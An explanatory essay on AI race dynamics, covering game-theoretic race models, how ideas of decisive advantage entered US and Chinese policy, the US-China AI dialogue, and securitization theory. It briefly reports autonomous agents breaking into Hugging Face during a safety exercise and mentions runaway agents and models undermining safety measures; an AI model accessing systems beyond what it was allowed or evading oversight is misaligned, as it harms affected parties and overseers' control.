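Even good safety research prompted by a warning can encourage people to take more risk, as a driver with better brakes may go faster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) found this effect, called risk compensation, in a model of two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology.

In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but also a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states more than losing would. Each state's knowledge improves by chance over time, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

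In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and a single use of the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If a single use of the powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states use it at every opportunity. Between 17% and 20%, a state that is behind waits. Above 20%, both wait while one is ahead, and if the other catches up, they use only the weaker version. An improvement that cut the danger of the powerful version from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to use it at every opportunity and raise the overall risk of disaster. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available to them, so the effect does not depend on a failure to coordinate.

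Once the states use the powerful version at every stage, further improvements in safety only help. States that are bitter enemies reach that point sooner, so safety research helps more reliably in a bitter race than in a mild one. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share small safety advances with rival powers until they add up to a large one, or work on making a weaker version safe enough for states to prefer it. They do not conclude that anyone should give up safety research.

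Risk compensation can occur only where people are already holding back. Companies already sell chatbots to anyone who will pay, so making a chatbot a little safer can't do much damage this way. The argument is stronger for systems that people still hold back out of fear, such as fully autonomous weapons or Claude Mythos Preview.

In the same paper, Stafford and colleagues found that when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, a race can be more dangerous with one state behind than with the two level. The state that is behind must gamble on technology it barely understands to get performance it could reach more safely if it had caught up. If it is hopelessly far behind, or doesn't much mind losing, it prefers to wait. In Armstrong's two-team example, by contrast, a longer lead always allows the leader to be more careful.

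### A catastrophe that everyone shares

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a bigger potential catastrophe may make no difference to how careful the competitors in a race for AGI are.

Here is his argument with invented numbers. Two players can each deploy an AGI at a cost of 10. There is an 80% chance that it works, in which case whoever deployed it gets its whole value and the other gets nothing. There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 100. A player who lets the rival go first faces the same 20% chance of the same loss, so the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. The player compares an 80% chance of getting the AGI's value with the cost of 10, and will want to go first if that value is more than 12.5.

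When the catastrophe is included, however, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 37.5. For any prize between 12.5 and 37.5, the players rush to deploy even though each expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If the loss from the catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the top of the region rises to 262.5, but the players still rush once the prize passes 12.5. Telling both players that the catastrophe is worse than they thought therefore does not change what they do.

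Fear of a catastrophe can even make rivals deploy AGI sooner. Suppose each player believes that its own AGI would have an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival go first adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing 100. Avoiding that is worth 10, which covers the entire cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the AGI had no commercial value. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, so the most worried player has the most reason to hurry, provided it distrusts its rival.

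The founders of the leading laboratories made much the same argument, and it can be right. If one player is safer and the other would otherwise deploy at the same moment, the world is better off when the safer one goes first. The argument does harm when both players believe they are the safer one, because both then hurry. In Tan's model, having less time means that the winner does less safety research.

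The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one player waits, the other goes ahead. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, each state's own precautions affect the chance of disaster, and expected safety stays the same or rises as the average harm from a disaster increases. Tan also describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model covers the period before a race begins, while his covers one already under way. If he is right, early warnings have a better chance of helping than late ones.

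Tan suggests changing the players' incentives rather than their fears, either by making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the harm or by having the winner share the prize. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 100, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize's value would eliminate the suicide region. Sharing the prize can also reduce enmity, because it makes losing less painful.

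### Rivals who can slow down together

People who favour racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates that view with example payoffs before criticizing it. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

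Suppose a warning convinces both sides that racing is dangerous even for a lone racer, so that racing alone is worth 2.5 and racing together is worth 1. Each side now does best to hold back if the other does, and the remaining reason to race is the belief that the other side will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that each side has some control over this belief, because a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race.

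In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied this possibility in more detail after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. In their model, two firms race with no finish line and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, and the firms are in danger only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

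When racing is only slightly dangerous, both firms race and lasting restraint is unstable. When it is very dangerous, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing at full speed is not an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

In one example from this middle range, two level firms can each expect profits worth 0.40 on the model's scale if both keep to the pace of safety research, compared with about 0.345 if both race. But a firm that is slightly ahead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival races on, and that small loss, about 1.5%, is enough to keep it racing. A warning that makes racing look more dangerous can move firms out of the range where restraint is impossible. But if the same warning also leads them to believe that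 their competitors will never slow down, they may keep racing even though both would expect higher profits if both slowed down.

The firms in this model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to everyone else would find restraint easier.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours restraint because it lets firms grow quickly while staying within what is safe. This is more encouraging than the risk compensation Stafford and colleagues found. The models differ partly because safety research raises the speed at which firms can grow safely in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while in Stafford and colleagues' model it makes a particular gamble less dangerous.

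Transparency also seems more helpful when firms can respond to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams choose once, so they can use information about a rival only to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use it to check that a rival is holding back. If a firm can hide its best AI models, it can build a lead before the rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, firms may then keep holding back only if the delay between building an AI model and revealing it is short enough. A warning that leads companies or governments to hide their progress could therefore remove their main means of slowing down together.

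Rivals may also be able to bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled pacts in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

### Where the models fit AI badly

Most of these models have one winner. If second place is nearly as good as first, enmity is low and racers have little reason to skimp on safety. The scholars Hatz reviewed mostly agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. But a government that wrongly believes the winner will rule the world will still act as though enmity were high, so a false claim about the prize can do as much harm as a true one.

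In the models of Armstrong and Tan, all the danger also comes from a single deployment by the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that catastrophe could come at many stages, including long after the first AGI, which could give people a chance to learn from early failures. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues found more danger in a version where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. Safety can fall by 45% when both states' tests matter equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own capability or the other's.

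Race models assume that safety always slows developers down, which fits some precautions much better than others. Training GPT-3 on human feedback made it better at following instructions and much easier to sell, so a competitor that skipped this step would have fallen behind. But delaying a finished model for months of testing gives rivals that time to advance. Race models are therefore more relevant to decisions about when to stop or wait than to everything companies call safety.

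Nearly all of this work also treats the set of competitors as fixed, although one of the main complaints about AI warnings is that they created new ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that most states never started a nuclear weapons programme. Staying out of a race is often sensible, and a government is more likely to do so if nobody has convinced it that the winner will be able to dominate the losers.

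## How the promise of decisive power entered US and Chinese policy

A government has more reason to rush toward AGI if it believes the first country to build it could dominate all the others. That belief came in good part from people who were warning about AI. It is harder to establish whether they also brought the belief into government policy, because officials had many other reasons to see AI as a contest with China.

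### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mainly a warning that people could lose control of a machine much cleverer than they are. But Bostrom also considered what the first project to build such a machine could do with it, and he used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough for complete world domination. A fast takeoff could give a project such a lead, because a head start of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up.

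Software that improves faster than its makers can follow is hard for them to correct and hard for a rival to match, so the same premise implies both danger and a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage, national security depends on who that is, and a rival is racing or probably will. Many warnings about AI include the first two. The other two require only a hostile country, which for Americans was usually China.

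According to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

The best evidence that the warnings influenced the Biden administration concerns its staff. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran. He later worked at the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 urged the government to multiply Pentagon spending on AI by five. WIRED named him among a small group of officials behind the chip export controls of October 2022. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks, funded two think tanks close to the administration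 and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. (Transformer, which reports all this, discloses that the same foundation is its own main funder.)

Transformer reports that after ChatGPT came out, people in Washington's policy circles began to say that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever reached it first a "decisive strategic advantage". That phrase is Bostrom's, and officials are unlikely to have arrived at it by chance, though they could have started worrying about a powerful rival without his ideas. Its use is evidence of his influence, but it doesn't show that the idea decided any policy, since someone who had never heard of Bostrom could have wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army.

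By the end of Biden's term, his administration was intensely focused on China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two Axios journalists who had spoken privately with his senior advisers. The journalists reported that the advisers talked about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but always returned to keeping China from winning the AI race: "Nothing else matters, they basically said."

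### Aschenbrenner and the Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay that combined the warning and the call to race in a single argument. He took seriously the risk that superintelligence would go wrong. He also predicted that China's rulers would eventually grasp the importance of AGI, putting "the free world's very survival" at risk. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and electricity, build a large lead, then "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on alignment. He thought this strong position would also allow the country to set up an international safety regime.

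In the simplest race models, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that much else has to go right. China must not attack before the Americans succeed. The United States must then be able to intimidate China, or else disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. American leaders must also want to use their lead to improve safety, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make Chinese totalitarianism permanent, but an American monopoly could give a dictator in the United States the same opportunity.

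Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the essay has "reportedly" been influential in US policy circles, which is weak evidence of its influence there. Investors certainly paid attention. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon afterwards, and Transformer says it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres.

Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. The timing and wording suggest that the commissioners had read Aschenbrenner, but don't prove it. Altman had been comparing AI projects to the Manhattan Project since 2015, and in May 2023 Samuel Hammond had called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Any American who wants the government to fund a huge technical effort is likely to make that comparison. Proving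 his influence on the commissioners would require a citation, a draft or a commissioner's own account.

A commission on China would naturally worry about Chinese technology, but this one asked specifically for AGI, an idea few officials would have taken seriously ten years earlier. Those who had kept the idea alive since then were mostly people who hoped for AGI or feared it. But by 2024 the heads of the leading companies were saying they would soon build it, so the commissioners did not need to learn about it from the people giving warnings.

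### Dominance without AGI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI". The administration proposed to remove regulatory barriers, build data centres faster and use more AI in government, especially in the Defense Department.

Several of the plan's supporters dismissed AGI, though one would expect them to care a great deal about it if Bostrom's idea lay behind the plan. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That is a contest for market share, which can have a leader but has no point at which the leader can start giving everyone else orders. Because it has no finish line,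 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wouldn't count it as a race.

Officials who rejected the doomers' central premise still treated AI as a race and used that to argue against regulation, which weakens the claim that doomers persuaded the White House to race. The plan resembles "Situational Awareness" mainly in its talk of winning.

Trump's own remarks are closer to Bostrom's. In September 2026, when calls for an AI slowdown had reached Washington, he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. The warning clearly came first, and the president answered it by invoking the race. But his administration had been saying much the same for over a year, so the warning may have prompted the remark without changing the administration's position. Trump has also begun to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he considers "artificial intelligence" a poor name. Bostrom used the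 word for machines that far surpass people, while Trump uses it for the whole technology, so the shared term is weak evidence of Bostrom's influence.

### The older rivalry and the lobbyists

Much of this competition would probably have happened without any warnings about AGI. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. AlphaGo had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie two months earlier. A national plan takes longer than two months to prepare, so if either match influenced it, AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 is the more likely one. The warnings had at most a distant connection with AlphaGo, through DeepMind's early funding.

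The United States was already treating China as its main technological competitor. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the US first restricted individual firms, then extended the restrictions to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. None of these restrictions required a belief in AGI. ChatGPT's success later made AGI seem plausible to officials whom essays had not convinced, but it can't explain the export controls, which came a month before ChatGPT's release.

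Technology companies are another possible cause. *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how these firms used the China race to get contracts, looser rules and other favours. An article in Transformer by one of the co-authors gives much of the evidence. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, appearing before the Senate after a privacy scandal, warned that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that California's proposed safety-testing law would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action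 Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules.

Other companies made similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes submissions from Anthropic, on China's efforts to build powerful AI with military uses, and from Google, on a "global AI competition". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says the arms-race story is a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

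This evidence shows that companies used the race story and profited from it, but not that they made officials believe it. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at New America, says it is an open secret in Washington that one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If so, the lobbyists were exploiting a fear that officials already had. Anthropic and Nvidia also drew opposite conclusions from the story. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling them.

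The lobbying also partly overlaps with the warnings. Palantir and Meta were not acting out of fear that AI would escape control, but Amodei had worried about that for years. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed that a group of democracies scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. The group could then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming democratic. When he lobbies Washington about China, his position fits both his warning and his company's interest.

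The evidence suggests that the warnings helped convince some participants in the AI rivalry that it could be won decisively, though they probably did not create the rivalry. The evidence for this influence is strongest for the Biden years. The older rivalry and the lobbying are enough to explain the Action Plan.

### Is China racing?

In public, the Chinese government treats AI mostly as a way to improve the economy. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Officials want to spread AI through existing industries and offset the effects of an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread across the whole economy and did not belong to whoever had them first.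 Even the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

Public documents are limited evidence, since a government would be unlikely to mention a secret AGI programme in a Five-Year Plan. The distribution of computing power is better evidence, because a serious state effort would need a huge number of chips in one place. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to gather them. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their leading models, which would be odd if the aim were to dominate the world with them.

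Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of investment and that the authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The travel instruction sounds more like the early stages of a strategic race. China is also developing its own chips, and US treasury secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it could buy under licence, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

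China's low spending could mean that it doesn't want to race or that it can't afford to. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks that betting everything on scale would make little sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less capital. Such companies might change course if they had more of both. But many Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models lead to AGI, and some think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

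Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The evidence supports this, though China's position could change. China is competing hard in AI, and several of its companies want to build AGI, but there is little sign that its government believes the first country to build it will rule the others.

### How a mistaken belief could start the race

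In the previous section's invented example, two countries both understand the danger of racing. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2.5 and the other gets 0. Neither knows what the other will do, so each must choose based on how likely it thinks the other is to race.

| Chance that the rival is racing | Expected payoff from holding back | Expected payoff from racing |
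|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Racing becomes the better choice once the chance that the other side is racing passes one in three. If China is not racing, but American officials have heard so much about a race that they put the chance at 40%, they will start an AGI programme. Chinese officials can see that programme, so they put the chance that America is racing at 100% and start one too. The Americans then discover the Chinese programme and conclude that they were right all along. This can happen even if nobody lies and the Americans initially think that China is probably not racing.

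Advocates of racing tend to assume that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. If so, a false belief about the other side can't cause a race, because the country would race anyway. A self-fulfilling race is a danger only for countries that would rather both hold back than win alone, which is the preference a warning about AI is meant to create. Someone who persuades a government that AGI is dangerous, and in the same essay that China is certain to build it, may therefore undo much of the good the warning does.

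In an essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Such a story might spread through documents like the Action Plan. At an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line had made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which American technology controls provoke Chinese countermeasures and then harsher American measures. These countermeasures make each government readier to believe the worst, but they are mostly about trade and chips, so they do not show that China has begun to race for AGI.

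### The case for racing anyway

If China is going to race whatever the United States does, the last row of the table applies and holding back is a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. Advocates of racing can add that wrongly holding back is a worse error than racing unnecessarily. If AGI gives its owner lasting control of the world, a loss to a dictatorship could be permanent, while an unnecessary race wastes money and reduces the safety margin.

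They also doubt that going slowly would make AI much safer. Alignment researchers learn most from the most capable systems, because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have hoped to use advanced AI to help with alignment. If safety research depends on capable systems, a slower race would delay safety fixes as well as dangerous systems. Bessent gives a more immediate reason, telling CNBC that American frontier laboratories are the country's best defence against attacks that use Chinese models, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

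Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an opponent is never certain to race, and that the United States partly controls how likely the opponent is to do so. Fear of permanent defeat can also be used to justify excessive risks. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. A country that fears lasting domination might also attack its rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely between nuclear powers at present, but would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

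A national lead also may not give AI companies more time for safety work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the observation that the race to AGI is mainly among American companies. Being a year ahead of China gives OpenAI no room for extra testing if Anthropic is only a month behind OpenAI. A government project that merged the laboratories would remove this pressure, which is probably the best safety argument for the Commission's proposal. But it would also show Beijing very clearly that the United States was racing to build AGI first.

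### The US–China AI dialogue

Worry about AI has also brought the US and Chinese governments together. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), AI first became a topic at a US-China summit in 2023, when Biden met Xi Jinping. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева* reported that officials held a first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China also complained about American restrictions. Later that year Biden and Xi agreed that people must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons.

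Little more happened until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new dialogue. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* connects the renewed interest with fears that hackers would exploit Claude Mythos Preview. Bessent said he particularly wanted to keep such models away from "non-state actors". Anthropic's warning about its own product may therefore have helped start talks between rivals. But both leaders also wanted calmer relations and a trade truce, and might have added AI to the agenda anyway.

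In late September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. Beijing said that it respected the American wording, but its spokesman kept calling it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to disclose.

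That summer, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that unauthorized access by an autonomous agent would likely trigger a notification. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

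A notification channel could change how likely each government thinks a race is, even though it doesn't slow anyone down. An unexplained attack by a runaway agent looks much like a deliberate one, and a prompt call could keep the victim from thinking it was deliberate. Talks about testing might do more. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. If each side knew how the other tested its models, it would have some evidence of whether the other was cutting corners.

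The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement. At the White House the next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

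Bessent had described the dialogue as established, but at the start of December it was still unclear whether delegations had held the formal round planned for November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their trade truce was set to expire on 10 January 2027.

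## How security framings can crowd out caution

When officials treat AI as a matter of national survival, they can spend more freely and override objections that would otherwise stop them. This can be useful in a real emergency, but it can also remove the testing, outside criticism and delay that people who warn about AI usually want.

### How something becomes a security issue

In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars linked to a peace research institute in Copenhagen developed a theory of how this happens, which they called securitization. As *Against Aschenbrenner* summarizes it, someone with authority, such as a president, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value (the "referent object"), usually the state. If the audience whose consent the speaker needs accepts the claim, the speaker can take measures that normal politics would not allow. Governments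 justified Covid lockdowns and the detention of terrorism suspects without trial in this way.

The same essay illustrates how little this depends on the number of deaths. Suppose a country builds a coal plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten of its neighbour's citizens every year. Almost nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the country instead fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

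Under the theory, a threat can be real, but people still have to agree to treat it as a security threat, and sometimes they refuse. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, gives the example of American attempts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European firms that have used the hardware without trouble may not be convinced.

Someone who says that AI could kill everyone, and calls for a worldwide moratorium, is also trying to securitize AI, but with humanity as the thing to be protected. The risk is that a government accepts that there is an emergency but tries to protect the nation instead. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* found both versions in 25 statements about AI from government agencies, technical bodies and the media. It also found that some statements named an adversary to justify extraordinary measures, while others described risks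 that ordinary regulation could reduce.

### Sears and the control of atomic energy

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why states often fail to protect humanity as a whole. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a security policy that puts human survival first, and warned that the usual national-security approach could make threats to humanity worse. His later dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, examined three cases: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the treaty banning biological weapons, and AI since 2014.

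There is no world government to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the decision falls to the great powers. Sears thought the outcome depended on whether the balance of power was stable, who had influence at home and what they wanted, and what leaders believed about the threat. When these conditions favour a national view of security, each power fears its rival more than it fears the shared danger.

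*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates the search for a way to control atomic energy to 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the American government, proposed an international authority that would own every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, including uranium mines and enrichment plants. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), countries would do only non-dangerous work themselves, and would need a licence from the authority even for that. A country running its own enrichment plant would have been breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

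Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators and that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order would have left one side exposed while it waited for the other to keep its word. The plan failed, and "the nuclear arms race ensued," according to *The Baruch Plan*, a later study for the U.S. Congress.

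This fits Sears's account well, since both governments had heard that the bomb endangered everyone but still worried mainly about each other. But it is hard to know how much the national framing contributed. Stalin had made the Soviet bomb a crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and might have rejected any plan that left the Americans armed for a while. When rivals distrust each other, their leaders will talk about national security and treaties between them will tend to fail, even if the talk has no effect on the treaties.

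*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a 2026 journal article building on Sears's work, points out that people in the 1940s also disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity at all. People disagree about AI in the same way today, so a government can prioritize the danger to the nation partly because it finds that danger easier to believe. A national framing does not always prevail over a global one. *Against Aschenbrenner* counts the ozone layer and biological weapons among the cases where states at least partly accepted a threat to humanity and acted on it.

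National security and humanity's security also overlap. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, notes that a policy that ends in the collapse of civilization also fails to protect national security. But putting humanity first may have its own dangers, because a body with emergency powers to save the species would be hard to refuse and perhaps hard to dissolve. Hobson and Corry (2023), responding to Sears in *Existential security*, asked whether his approach would safeguard humanity or globalize power.

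*Against Aschenbrenner* applies Sears's distinction to "Situational Awareness". Aschenbrenner mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three describe a race with China. Word counts are a crude measure, and Aschenbrenner did warn that superintelligence could go wrong.

The essay's better objection is to his plan to build a lead over China and then use part of it for safety. A government that has told its citizens that national survival depends on AI supremacy will find it hard to give up any of its lead voluntarily. It may also keep accelerating when no serious competitor exists, because it can never be sure that there isn't one.

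### What "safety" means to an engineer

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI-safety organizations have changed the meaning of "safety" in ways that could make military systems more dangerous. Engineers call a system safe if it doesn't harm people or its surroundings beyond a level that society has agreed to tolerate, which they often express as a number. For example, an emergency shutdown system may fail up to once in every ten times it is needed at the lowest of four standard grades, and at most once in 10,000 at the highest.

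AI companies more often test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help an enemy make a biological weapon. A model could pass all those tests and still mistranslate an intercepted phone call and direct a missile at the wrong house. Khlaaf and Myers West similarly criticize how AI laboratories use the term "safety case". It traditionally means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one particular use. Laboratories now apply it to claims such as that a model will not try to undermine its developers' safety measures. These claims don't include a failure rate or specify a use, but a military official who sees the term may assume that the system has met the traditional standard.

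Khlaaf and Myers West also object to who is setting the standard. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered risk analysis, thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and elected representatives should decide which to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He worked this out during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason a race with China should excuse AI companies from doing the same.

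Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Companies conceal how they build their models, and the military classifies how it uses them, so outsiders may be unable to check either. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile-phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target in Gaza. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or children who didn't have one. An outside reviewer could have spotted that flaw quickly, but the public learned of it from journalists.

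Khlaaf and Myers West show that AI companies use engineering terms loosely. They do not identify a military standard that anyone formally lowered, and some of their evidence shows officials being careful. The US Navy's chief information officer, for example, said that commercial language models had inherent security weaknesses and did not recommend them for operational use. It is also unclear how much warnings about extinction had to do with any of this. They quote Vice President JD Vance telling a Paris summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Vance was rejecting the warnings, and he wanted to sell American AI whether or not it posed an extinction risk. They suggest that speculative talk about AI made "safety" easier to mock, which is plausible, but they offer no evidence that Vance would otherwise have taken the word seriously.

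He said that building things such as "reliable power plants" would win the future, but power plants are reliable largely because engineers spent decades worrying about safety.

### Regulation as disloyalty

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri examines how talk of an AI race with China turns into an argument against rules. He calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice," the idea that a country should win first and regulate later because beating China matters more than anything oversight could achieve. Anyone who proposes a safety law then appears to be helping the enemy. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, while also warning of grave dangers from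 AI.

Abiri thinks the argument holds only if going faster produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and being first adds more to a country's security than careless deployment takes away.

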